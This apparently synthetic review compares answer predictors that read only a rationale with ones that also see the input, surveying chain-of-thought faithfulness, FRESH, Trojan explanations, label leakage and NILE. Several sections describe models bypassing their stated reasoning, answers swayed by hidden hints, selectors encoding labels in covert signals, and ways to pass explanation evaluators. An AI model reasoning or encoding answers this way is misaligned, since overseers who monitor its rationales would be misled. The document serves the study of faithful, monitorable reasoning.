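# Whether answer predictors behind a reasoning bottleneck should also see the original input

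## The two designs and how they are compared

Some question-answering systems work in two stages. The first produces a rationale, a text meant to justify an answer, and the second, the answer predictor, turns the rationale into the answer. The rationale may be sentences extracted from a document, a written explanation, or a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step working a language model writes before it answers. The stages may be two separate models or one model in two roles. Developers use rationales partly because intermediate steps improve accuracy on hard problems and partly because people can read them. A rationale is useful to readers only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer.

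The two designs differ in what the answer predictor reads. Suppose the input is the word problem "A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and sells 30 pens. How many are left?" and the first stage writes the rationale "12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 30 = 66". A *rationale-only predictor* receives only the rationale, while an *input-visible predictor* also receives the problem. With Q for the input, R for the rationale and A for the answer, both designs first draw a rationale from p(R | Q). The rationale-only predictor then answers from p(A | R), and the input-visible predictor from p(A | Q, R). In the rationale-only design, Q can affect A only through R, which makes R a *reasoning bottleneck*. In the input-visible design, Q can also affect A directly, and any such direct influence is a *bypass*.

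Language models are input-visible by default, because each new word depends on all the text before it, including the question. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a reason why developers have mostly kept this design. Training data supply the correct answer, but many chains of thought are valid for the same question. If training forces the chain alone to determine the answer from the start, the chain may degenerate into text that merely states the answer. Keeping the question visible helps the model write and interpret its chain, but it also allows a shortcut from the question to the answer. They define a process as faithful if p(A | Q, R) = p(A | R), which means that the predictor may see the question Q, but once it has the chain of thought R, the question doesn't change its prediction of the answer A.

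### The parts of the input

Q can have up to four parts: the wording of the question, the answer options, documents, and hints. A hint is a cue that can sway the answer without bearing on the problem. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) uses the hint "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D", which sometimes makes a model switch to D.

Studies that hide the input hide different parts of it. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) trains a classifier that sees only snippets of a document, plus the query if the task has one. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) removes the question from a commonsense test but keeps the answer options. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) replaces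 the whole question with the chain of thought. These differences matter for comparing accuracy losses, because a predictor that still has the query does not need a rationale that restates it, and a predictor that sees three answer options can do fairly well with a vague explanation that would be useless for an open question.

Papers also differ in how they hide the question. Viteri and colleagues delete its text. In *CASE*, Wang and colleagues use an attention mask, which prevents the model from using the internal states of some tokens (the word-pieces it processes) when it processes others. The mask blocks direct access to the question when the model predicts the answer. However, the model computed the internal states of the chain of thought while the question was visible, and those states may carry more information than the written words do. A masked predictor is therefore close to, but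 not exactly, p(A | R), if R means the text that a person can read.

### What hiding the input costs

The cost has an exact form for an ideal predictor, one that always reports the true probabilities given what it has read. Score it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct answer. Its average loss from the rationale alone is the conditional entropy H(A | R), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading R. With the input as well, the average loss is H(A | Q, R). The difference is

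H(A | R) − H(A | Q, R) = I(A; Q | R),

the conditional mutual information between answer and input, or how much Q still tells about A once R is known. It is never negative, so an ideal predictor cannot lose by seeing more. Nor is the quantity an accident of choosing log loss. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, show that with three or more possible answers it is the only measure of the benefit of extra information, up to a constant factor, that satisfies one mild requirement: recoding the answer without losing anything relevant must not increase the benefit.

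In a question with four equally likely options, the rationale might rule out two, and the question's wording might settle which of the other two is right. The ideal rationale-only predictor then has 1 bit of uncertainty and 50% accuracy, while the ideal input-visible predictor has no uncertainty and 100% accuracy, so the gap is 1 bit. Real explanations can leave this kind of gap. Wiegreffe and colleagues cite the rationale "A woman is not a person", which could support either "contradiction" or "entailment" as the relation between two sentences, depending on the sentences.

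However, a given number of bits does not correspond to a fixed gain in accuracy. Suppose the rationale makes one of two options 70% likely, and seeing the question changes that to 80% in half the cases and 60% in the other half. The question adds about 0.035 bits of information, but the best guess never changes, so accuracy is 70% with or without it. An experiment that reports only accuracy can therefore miss a dependence on Q that the probabilities would reveal.

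In the ideal account, if the first stage wrote R from Q and had no other source of information about the correct answer, R cannot improve the accuracy of an input-visible predictor, which could already work out from Q anything R tells it. Rationales do improve accuracy in practice, so real predictors must fall short of the ideal, and the theory has to allow for limited computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this by defining information relative to a restricted family of predictors. The usable information in a text is the reduction in log loss that the best member of the family can get from it. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same information in the classical sense, but a reader who cannot break the cipher learns only from the plain text. Processing can therefore raise usable information. For example,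 rewriting a word problem as "96 − 30" helps a predictor that can subtract but is poor at reading word problems. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that such a transformation creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

A real predictor can be more accurate when it sees less text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, split a predictor's loss into unavoidable entropy and an approximation error, which measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. Entropy is lower with the full input, but a short rationale can be easier to fit, and the resulting drop in approximation error may outweigh the higher entropy. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested RoBERTa, a pretrained text classifier, on six datasets in which people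 had marked the relevant words. They compared a model trained and tested on full text with one trained on full text but tested on the marked words, and with one trained and tested on the marked words. On four of the six datasets, at least one of the models tested on the marked words was more accurate than the full-text model.

Two cautions apply to that result. First, people chose the marked words, and their choices can reveal the label. In the dataset E-SNLI, the marked words make up close to 40% of the text when one sentence entails the other but only 16% when the two are neutral, so the amount of remaining text is a clue. Second, part of the accuracy apparently lost by hiding text was due to the model's unfamiliarity with fragments, since retraining on the marked words gave higher accuracy in four datasets than only testing on them. Predictors trained on fragments can also fail on full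 text. Liu and colleagues report one, trained only on rationales from hotel reviews, that labelled every full review negative for cleanliness. A fair comparison therefore requires training each predictor on the kind of text it will read when tested.

### Repair and bypass

Three rationales for the pens problem show what a predictor gains from seeing the input, and how. They are the complete rationale, one that describes the method without numbers, and one with a subtraction error.

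| Rationale | Rationale-only predictor | Input-visible predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 30 = 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Multiply the boxes by the pens in each, then subtract the pens sold | Cannot tell | Can answer 66 |
| 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 30 = 56 | 56 if it copies the result, 66 if it redoes the subtraction | Can answer 66 |

The input-visible predictor can be right in all three cases. In the second it takes the missing numbers from the problem, and in the third it works the problem again and overrides the mistake. Both are *repair*, the use of Q to fill a gap in R or correct an error in it. In the third case, a careful rationale-only predictor could also catch the mistake, because the figures 96 and 30 appear in the rationale. That correction would use only text that the reader also has.

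Repair raises accuracy by separating the answer from the stated reasoning. The calculation in the third rationale ends in 56, but the predictor answers 66, and the calculation that produced 66 appears nowhere. Repair is thus a bypass of the rationale that improves the answer, and nothing in the design limits the bypass to improvements. If "a professor thinks 56 are left" is added to the problem, an input-visible predictor may answer 56 even when the rationale is flawless. A monitor who relies on the rationale cannot predict either event.

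Training can also lead a model to favour the direct route. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained very small language models on chains like the one in the pens problem, such as 12 × 8 − 30 → 96 − 30 → 66, using arithmetic modulo 97. To see which part a model used, they changed the middle expression but not the first. If 96 becomes 50, a "stepwise" model answers 20 and a "skip-step" model still answers 66. They then corrupted a share of the middle expressions in the training data while keeping the final answers correct. The models remained stepwise below a critical noise level and shifted sharply towards skip-step answering above it. In a single training run with errors in 1% of the prompts and 10% of the middle expressions, the model was stepwise at first, then became maximally uncertain whenever the prompt and reasoning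 disagreed, and eventually ignored the reasoning.

The models switch because training to minimise errors teaches them to rely on the question when it is more reliable than the working. They kept relying on the intermediate step for longer when going straight from the prompt was much harder than going from that step, which suggests that bypass is a greater risk on easy problems than on hard ones. These are toy networks with one reasoning step, so the thresholds should not be assumed to hold for large models.

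### Three properties and two tests

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) breaks faithfulness into three properties. In its definitions, A is the system's answer, right or wrong, whereas A was the correct answer in the calculation of accuracy cost.

- *Sufficiency*: R alone is enough to determine A, so H(A | R) is low. The pens rationale without numbers fails.
- *Completeness*: once R is known, Q tells nothing more about A, so I(A; Q | R) is close to zero. A hint that changes the answer and leaves no trace in the rationale violates it.
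- *Necessity*: changing R changes A. A predictor that solves the pens problem from the question and ignores the working fails, however good the working is.

Completeness uses the same expression as the accuracy gap. When computed with correct answers, the expression measures how much an ideal predictor loses by not seeing Q. If the system's own answers are used instead, it measures how much they depend on Q in ways that R does not account for. The two values are equal for an input-visible predictor that is always right. Therefore, if the rationale leaves out something the correct answer depends on, no predictor can be both perfectly accurate and free of bypass unless the rationale is improved.

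Jia and colleagues describe the three properties as logically independent, which is nearly true. Since I(A; Q | R) can never exceed H(A | R), a perfectly sufficient rationale is also complete if both are computed from the same answers, but they score sufficiency with an outside model, so this may not hold exactly. A complete rationale need not be sufficient, because a vague rationale is trivially complete when the system's answer is random. Necessity differs from the other two because records of R and A cannot establish it. If an input-visible predictor is given the complete pens rationale, R and A will agree perfectly whether or not it read R. A rationale can also be necessary without being complete. A predictor that takes its method from the number-free rationale and its figures from the problem will answer 126 if "subtract" becomes "add", so it depends on the rationale even though half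 of what it uses is in the problem.

Older work on extracted passages uses some of the same words for slightly different scores. In Carton and colleagues' version, sufficiency compares the probability of the model's original answer on the full text with its probability on the rationale alone, and comprehensiveness measures how far that probability falls when only the rationale is removed. Such scores need a baseline. In one of their examples, nobody had marked any words in a harmless comment because it contained no personal attack. The empty rationale scored 0.971 out of 1 for sufficiency because the model predicted "no attack" by default.

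Two tests follow from the definitions: changing R while holding Q fixed tests necessity, and changing Q while holding R fixed tests completeness. The controlled indirect and direct effects in *CASE* are versions of these, and Jia and colleagues approximate them with gradients and attention masks. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) uses a graded form of the first test, which cuts the reasoning short at different points, or inserts errors, and counts how often the answer stays the same.

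Suppose one test changes the pens rationale to "86 − 30 = 56" and leaves the problem unchanged. A rationale-only predictor sees only that line, so it has no basis for any answer but 56. An input-visible predictor that still answers 66 has failed the test of necessity, but the result does not show whether it corrected the line or ignored it. Suppose a second test restores "96 − 30 = 66" and changes the problem to boxes of 9 pens. The rationale-only predictor still answers 66 because it cannot see the change, so the test only confirms that the question is hidden from it. An input-visible predictor that answers 78 has solved the new problem correctly and bypassed the rationale, while one that answers 66 has followed the rationale to a wrong answer.

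*RFEval* (2026) calls answers of that last kind "faithfully wrong". The benchmark gives reasoning models an argument for an incorrect answer. Across models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also finds no consistent association between its unfaithfulness scores and whether the answer is correct. Because neither accuracy nor faithfulness can substitute for the other, a comparison of the two designs has to report them separately.

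### What the bottleneck leaves open

The rationale "The answer is 66" is sufficient, complete and, for a rationale-only predictor, necessary, but it contains no reasoning. The bottleneck constrains only the second stage, p(A | R), and not how the first stage produces R.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) argues that when a system selects words from a text, a powerful enough selector can make the prediction itself and encode it in the words it selects. Liu and colleagues give the example of a selector that has implicitly recognised a beer review as negative. It could include a hyphen in the rationale for negative reviews and leave hyphens out for positive ones, so that the predictor only needs to check for a hyphen. The rationale would then determine the answer perfectly but give a reader no information about the beer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social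 Attribution* (2020) describes a subtler case, in which the selector extracts the single word "nice" from a mixed product review. The prediction follows trivially from that word, but the selector has already decided how to weigh the praise against the complaints, and nobody can inspect that decision.

Written reasoning has the same weakness in principle. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could compute the answer first and store it in the chain of thought, though they argue that their training discourages hidden codes. For extracted passages, Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows with certainty which part of the document the classifier used, but cannot readily explain why the extractor chose it.

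## Classifiers that read only extracted passages: FRESH

The rationale-only design has been studied longest in text classification. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) splits a classifier into two neural networks. A selector chooses which words of a text to keep, and an answer predictor reads only those words. The paper's main test used beer reviews whose writers had rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. If the system predicts five stars for appearance, a good rationale would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

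Nobody told the selector which words to keep. The training data held only reviews and ratings, and training adjusted both networks together to minimise

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped words).

The squared error favours words that suffice for the prediction, the λ₁ penalty favours short rationales, and the λ₂ penalty favours unbroken phrases. On about 1,000 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence by topic, 96% of the words selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance, compared with 95% for smell and 80% for palate. These figures show that the words were on topic, but the claim that they also determined the rating rests on the design, since the predictor read nothing else.

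Joint training was fragile. The choice to keep or drop a word is binary, so training has to sample many selections and reinforce those that lead to low loss. When Jain and colleagues reimplemented the method on short film-review sentences, its score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across five random seeds. Their own method, Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding (FRESH), avoids this problem by training the parts separately.

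### How FRESH works

FRESH has three steps:

1. *Score the tokens.* Train an ordinary classifier on the full text, then use it only to score the importance of each token. The score can be an attention weight, which reflects how much the classifier draws on a token, or a gradient, which measures how sensitive its output is to that token.
2. *Cut a snippet.* Keep a fixed share of the text, either the highest-scoring tokens wherever they occur or the unbroken span with the highest total score.
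3. *Train a separate predictor.* Train a new classifier on the snippets and the correct labels. It never sees a full text, in training or in use.

The scores don't have to explain the original classifier faithfully, because the system discards that classifier's answer. The new predictor also processes the snippet's words from scratch, so it receives none of the internal states computed from the full text. Those states can carry extra information past an attention mask.

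Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five datasets with BERT, a pretrained language model, and its variants. The scores below are macro F1, the average across classes of a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Snippet lengths are approximate. For each method, the table shows the variant that scored best on the test set, which slightly inflates the results.

| Dataset and task | Average text | Snippet | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' method |
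|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST: sentiment of a sentence | 17 words | 3 words | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| AGNews: topic of a news item | 30 words | 6 words | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference: result of a clinical trial | 349 words | 35 words | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Movies: sentiment of a full review | 728 words | 218 words | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC: whether an answer to a question is true | 297 words | 59 words | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

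The loss is largest on SST, where the predictor sees about three words, and is only one point on Movies and MultiRC. Neither small loss is strong evidence that FRESH finds the right passage. Jain and colleagues also had people make the predictions from snippets. On Movies, people named the correct sentiment for 92% of FRESH's unbroken snippets and 84% of random ones, since two hundred words from almost anywhere in a review usually reveal its verdict. On MultiRC, people were right 69% of the time with FRESH's snippets, 65% with random ones and 87% with passages that human annotators had marked. FRESH's snippets evidently often lacked the evidence, yet the classifier did almost as well with them as with the full text.

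### The query stays visible

Part of the explanation for MultiRC is that the predictor still reads the full query, which includes the proposed answer. In both MultiRC and Evidence Inference, FRESH cuts words only from the document, and the predictor reads the query along with the extracted snippet. The other three tasks have no separate query, so FRESH hides everything outside the snippet.

A classifier that sees the query may need little of the document to answer well. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, built a system that answers from the query and one sentence at a time, or from the query alone, and keeps the answer it is most confident in. On MultiRC it was 66.8% accurate, against 67.7% for a BERT classifier that read the whole document, although every MultiRC question requires evidence from at least two sentences. The system tended to answer "true" when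 the chosen sentence shared words with the proposed answer, and "false" otherwise. The full-text classifier seems to have behaved similarly. When Glockner and colleagues deleted all the marked evidence from the documents, that classifier still recognised 82% of the false answers but only 28% of the true ones. FRESH's small loss on MultiRC may therefore mean that the full-text model was making little use of the document's reasoning.

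The same paper shows that models can bypass the passage by using cues in the query. In FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia passages, some phrases in the claims correlate with the correct verdict. On a test set built so that those phrases no longer help, F1 fell from 90 to 65 for both the full-text model and the single-sentence system. Hiding most of the document gave no protection because both models could still see the misleading phrases in the claim.

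### When less text gives higher accuracy

In FRESH's results, no snippet predictor beat the full-text model. This seems to conflict with the comparison by Carton and colleagues, in which predictors restricted to human-marked words did better than full-text predictors on four of six datasets. The four were Movies, MultiRC, FEVER and E-SNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences are logically related. The exceptions were SST and WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks.

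Text length accounts for some of the pattern. The marked words make up 82 of 774 words in an average Movies review, and 54 of 321 in FEVER. Because a person has already marked the evidence, the model doesn't have to learn to find it. SST sentences average only 19 words in this version of the data, so the model has little text to search anyway. E-SNLI texts are also short, but a model can learn to guess the label partly from how many words are marked. That may be why accuracy on E-SNLI rose above the full-text level only after retraining on the marked words.

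A person who marks the relevant words may also decide the answer by choosing them. Glockner and colleagues print part of a negative film review in which four sentences praise the actors and a subplot, and the next concludes that "the film ultimately fails". In that extract, the annotator marked only words from the concluding sentence, so a predictor that reads just those words does not have to weigh the praise against the verdict. When Glockner and colleagues' own system trained without human marks, it reached only 61% on Movies, against 90% for full-text BERT. Training it on the marks raised this to 86%. Carton and colleagues' result thus shows how useful a very good selector would be, but it does not show that text can be hidden without losing accuracy when a model has to do the selecting.

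### When the selector has already decided

The main objection to this design is that a selector, like an annotator, can choose words that signal the label instead of words that justify it. A selector that can work out the label could pick something like the hyphen in the beer reviews to signal it.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a selector keeps only the first word of every negative text and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then label every text correctly from the word's position alone. The rationale is only one word long, but a reader learns nothing from it about why a text is negative.

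In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg call such rationales "Trojan explanations". The selector may encode the class in the positions of the words it selects, or in incidental tokens, such as commas for one class and full stops for another. It may also signal a class by leaving out evidence for every other class, so that the predictor falls back on a default.

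A selector can mislead without using any code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to occur in negative reviews, so it predicts "negative" and passes on the word "disappointed". That word is an imperfect clue in ordinary text, because people also write "not disappointed", but it is an excellent clue here because the selector passes it on only after predicting that the review is negative. The system therefore predicts, selects and predicts again, although it appears only to select and then predict. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the answer, but the rationale gives a reader no reason to expect that. Changing Q while holding R fixed cannot expose the problem either, because "Iran" affects the answer through the choice of R.

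To test whether selections carry such signals in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a system's decision from the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without seeing any words. For Lei and colleagues' method, it predicted 69% of decisions correctly on IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41% on AGNews, where chance is 25%. For FRESH, the figures were 54% and 35%. FRESH's patterns revealed less about the decision on four of the five datasets with results for both methods. This is to be expected, because FRESH's selector gets no feedback from the predictor, so training doesn't push the two to develop a code. But its importance scores still come from a classifier trained to predict the label from the full text, so the "Iran" problem remains. Jacovi and Goldberg also acknowledge that the experiment shows only that the patterns contain information about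 the decision, not that the predictor uses it. A selector that isn't encoding the label could also produce an informative pattern, for instance if unhappy reviewers tend to put their complaints last.

Liu and colleagues induced encoding deliberately and measured the effect. Before joint training on the palate ratings of beers, they taught the selector to keep the first token for one class and drop it for the other. They stopped this preparation at different levels of success:

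| Selector's accuracy at signalling the class beforehand | Final accuracy of the system | Overlap of rationales with human marks (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 87% | 44 |
| 67% | 84% | 43 |
| 71% | 84% | 11 |
| 76% | 88% | 9 |

The rationales became almost worthless while the rationale-only predictor's accuracy stayed about the same, so a developer tracking only that accuracy would not have noticed the change.

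A separate evaluator might detect such a code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proposes one called EVAL-X, which is trained on random subsets of the input. Random subsets contain no code, so EVAL-X learns what the words themselves indicate and should give a low score to a rationale that works only as a code. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes two ways to pass this check on the Movies data. The simpler one fills the rationale with tokens that are statistically associated with the label to be signalled. These rationales passed at every length from 10 to 100 tokens, although they used nothing from the classifier except its final answers. Such an evaluator can detect a meaningless hyphen used as a code, but it can't tell whether the selector chose a plausible word before or after settling on the answer.

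### Letting the full text back in

Three proposals try to fix the selector by using the hidden text somewhere else in the system. In all of them the selector reads the full text, both in training and in use. They differ in what the other parts read:

| Design | Text behind the final answer | Other use of the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Complement control | Rationale only | An extra predictor reads the unselected words, during training only |
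| DAR | Rationale only | An extra predictor learns from full texts beforehand, then judges rationales during training |
| Predict-select-verify | Full text | None: the same predictor rereads the rationale as a check, each time the system is used |

Yu and colleagues' remedy is *complement control*. While the selector trains, an adversary learns to predict the label from the words left out. The selector is penalized unless the rationale is more informative than those words by a set margin. A selector that keeps only the first or last word is therefore penalized, because all the real evidence remains in the words left out and the adversary can use it to predict the label.

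Yu and colleagues tested the adversary on a selector that could easily encode the label in its choice of words, because it first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to choose them. On short passages about the appearance of beers, a full-text classifier was 87.1% accurate. Without the adversary, a predictor that read only the rationale was 87.0% accurate, but one trained on the remaining words still reached 85.8%. The rationales, which averaged about eight words, had preserved accuracy but left out most of the evidence. With the adversary, the rationale predictor's accuracy fell slightly to 85.3%, and accuracy from the remaining words fell to 73.6%.

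That is a meaningful improvement with a small drawback, although 73.6% is still far above the 50% expected if the leftovers held no evidence. The penalty also doesn't keep anything out of the rationale. A selector could include a code alongside the real evidence, and the predictor might still rely on the code.

Liu and colleagues address this with *DAR* (Discriminatively Aligned Rationalization). They train a second predictor on full texts and freeze it, then train the selector to choose words from which both the ordinary predictor and the frozen one can recover the label. The frozen predictor never adapts to the selector, so it cannot learn that a hyphen means "negative". Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*, had already trained rationales to resemble the full text in both the model's internal features and its outputs. Liu and colleagues object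 that the full-text predictor in that method learns alongside the selector, so the selector's distortions can affect it.

In the hardest condition of the induced-encoding test, DAR's rationales scored 50 for overlap with human marks, compared with 9 for the plain system, but its accuracy was lower, at 79% against 88%. In a test with BERT on appearance ratings, without induced encoding, DAR also raised the overlap, from 21 to 73, while accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. Some of the accuracy of an unconstrained rationale-only system may therefore come from encoding. If so, FRESH-style comparisons with full-text models can understate how much accuracy an honest bottleneck loses. But overlap with human marks is an imperfect measure of honesty. The frozen predictor would probably still treat "disappointed" as evidence of a negative review, whether or not "Iran" was the reason for choosing it.

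Jacovi and Goldberg propose *predict-select-verify*, which removes the bottleneck. The predictor reads the full text and answers. The selector then picks words that support this answer, and the predictor rereads only those words to confirm that they lead to the same result. Jacovi and Goldberg also train the predictor on random fragments so that it can handle partial text. The selection cannot lower accuracy or determine the answer, because the predictor has already answered from the full text.

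In return, Jacovi and Goldberg claim less for the rationale. It is sufficient for the answer, but the predictor may also have relied on other words. Uninformative evidence, such as the single word "nice" from a long mixed review, can also pass the check easily. They therefore add a contrast, in which the user picks a rival answer and some words that seem to support it, and the system finds the smallest addition that restores the original answer.

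They demonstrate this on a few selected errors and do not measure how well it works in general. In one, the model had misclassified a news item about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. Given only the body of the article, it chose the correct label, business. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought the error back.

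## Judging entailment from written explanations: NILE

An extracted rationale contains only words from the input, so it often leaves out how those words connect. If a system extracts "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors", a reader cannot tell whether it relied on women being people or on the false idea that people are women. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) use this example in *e-SNLI* to argue for explanations in full sentences.

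The task is *natural language inference*. The input is two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The answer is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The pairs come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), whose premises are image captions. Crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each label, so the labels are balanced and guessing scores about 33%.

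The e-SNLI dataset adds explanations to SNLI's roughly 570,000 pairs. Annotators saw each pair with its correct label, highlighted the important words and wrote a justification, such as "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed". Camburu and colleagues asked for explanations that make sense without the pair, preferring "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". This makes the dataset favourable to a rationale-only predictor.

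### Explaining before predicting

Camburu and colleagues built such a system from two separately trained networks. The first reads the pair and writes an explanation, and the second chooses a label from the explanation alone. When the second network read human explanations, it was 96.83% accurate, even though some explanations, such as "A woman is a person", can support different labels for different pairs.

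With generated explanations, accuracy was 81.71%. A similar model that predicted the label directly from the pair, and wrote an explanation alongside, reached 83.96%, so hiding both sentences lowered accuracy by about two points. The explanations improved, however. In a sample of 100 pairs, 64% of those labelled correctly had a correct explanation, compared with 35% for the direct model. Some of that improvement came from a stronger generator, since an earlier version without an attention mechanism reached 50%. Camburu and colleagues conclude that a correct label from the explain-then-predict system is more likely to be right for the right reasons.

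Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, disagree. The training explanations all defend the correct label, so the generator must work out the label before it can write anything. The predictor may then recover that label from the explanation's wording without following its content. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, had already noticed that e-SNLI annotators tended to use different sentence patterns for different labels:

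- "X implies Y" for entailment
- "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral
- "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradiction

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a list of such templates covers 97.4% of the training explanations. The pattern can thus signal the label, much as a selector's choice of words can. If it does, the 96.83% figure shows that human explanations are enough to determine the label, but not that the predictor uses their reasoning.

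Kumar and Talukdar also point to contradictions that the 2019 paper found in the explain-then-predict system. Given a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the system wrote "Snowboarding is done outside" for one hypothesis and "Snowboarding is not done outside" for another. An automated search through SNLI's 9,824 test pairs found an estimated 443 distinct contradictions of this kind. One would expect them from a generator that picks a label and then fills in a matching template. However, Camburu and colleagues caution that an inconsistent pair of explanations could also accurately describe a faulty decision.

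### Measuring label leakage

Researchers call this problem *label leakage* because the explanation gives the label away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimate that about 97% of human e-SNLI explanations let a language model recover the label without seeing the pair. They do not regard leakage as a defect in itself, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious, but it is hard to tell whether the explanation also contains anything useful.

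Their metric measures how much an explanation helps a model that already has the pair. It computes the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then averages the two groups with equal weight. For human explanations on SNLI, the gain is 4.31 points, but 97% of those explanations leak, so the remaining 3% get half the weight in that average.

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) instead try to remove the words that give away the label. A small classifier that reads only the explanation identifies these words, and a second model rewrites them to suit each possible label. An evaluator then learns to make predictions that stay accurate across all the rewritten versions. In a test on true-or-false questions, Jiang and colleagues added "The answer is True", or its opposite, to human rationales. The evaluator's score rose only from 0.115 to 0.119, whereas the score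 from an evaluator without these precautions rose from 0.121 to 0.673.

### One explanation for every label

For NILE (Natural-language Inference over Label-specific Explanations), Kumar and Talukdar fine-tuned three copies of the language model GPT-2, each on the explanations for one label. For every new pair, all three models generate an explanation, whatever the correct label is. An answer predictor, which they call the explanation processor, then scores the candidate explanations.

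In one example, the premise describes a child reaching up to touch a plane's propeller, and the hypothesis is "A child is playing with a ball". The entailment generator writes "A propeller is a type of ball". The neutral generator writes that touching the propeller does not mean the child is playing with a ball. The contradiction generator writes "A child cannot touch the propeller of a plane while playing with a ball", which is the right choice of the three.

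Every pair now comes with an explanation in each of the three forms, so a processor that reads only explanations cannot find the answer from their form alone and has to judge their content. Sometimes this is easy, since a propeller is plainly not a ball. But for a premise about two women embracing and a hypothesis about sisters hugging goodbye, the entailment generator writes "Sisters are women". This is true, but entailment would require the women to be sisters. Detecting the problem requires knowing that the premise mentions women and the hypothesis mentions sisters.

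Kumar and Talukdar tried three processors, all based on RoBERTa:

- *Independent* scores each explanation separately, and the label with the highest score wins.
- *Aggregate* also treats evidence against entailment as evidence for contradiction, and the reverse.
- *Append* reads all three explanations as one text and scores the labels together.

They trained two versions of each processor, a rationale-only version called NILE-PH and an input-visible version called NILE-NS, which also reads the premise and hypothesis. They trained every system only on SNLI. The table gives accuracy (%) on the SNLI test set and on the "matched" development set of MultiNLI (MNLI), a corpus of several genres of speech and writing.

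| Processor | SNLI, explanations only | SNLI, pair visible | MNLI, explanations only | MNLI, pair visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 84.13 | 90.91 | 54.95 | 74.84 |
| Aggregate | 85.29 | 91.08 | 56.45 | 75.73 |
| Append | 88.11 | 91.12 | 61.33 | 77.07 |

On SNLI, hiding the sentence pair lowers Append's accuracy by 3 points and Independent's by nearly 7. Append can compare the explanations with one another, and it may also be able to reconstruct the hidden pair from them. Neutral explanations in particular tend to restate both sentences, as in "Two women embracing does not imply they are sisters hugging goodbye". Kumar and Talukdar removed training examples whose explanation contained the full text of either sentence, but close paraphrases remained, so some of Append's accuracy may come from input restated in the explanations.

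### Why the gap grows on unfamiliar text

On MNLI, hiding the pair lowers accuracy by about 16 points for Append and 20 for Independent, more than on SNLI. MNLI is also a harder task. A classifier that reads only the pair drops 12 points, from 91.49% on SNLI to 79.29% on MNLI, while Append without the pair drops 27. The extra drop probably comes largely from the generators, which learned to explain image captions. Annotators judged 92% of Append's explanations for correctly labelled SNLI pairs to be correct, but only 75% on MNLI.

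In one MNLI example, the premise is that the military paid for a woman's education, and the hypothesis is that it didn't. The contradiction generator produces "The military either paid for her education or they didn't". This is true in either case, so it gives a rationale-only processor little evidence for choosing a label. A processor that also sees the pair can compare the two sentences directly. The poorer the explanation, the more a predictor gains from seeing the input, which lets it compensate for the explanation's faults. However, the explanations are also unfamiliar text for the processor, and these results do not separate its mistakes from those of the generators.

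The explanations do not improve accuracy on either corpus. The classifier that reads only the sentence pair beats every version of NILE, by a few tenths of a point on SNLI and by at least two points on MNLI. The input-visible processors are accurate because they also read the sentence pair.

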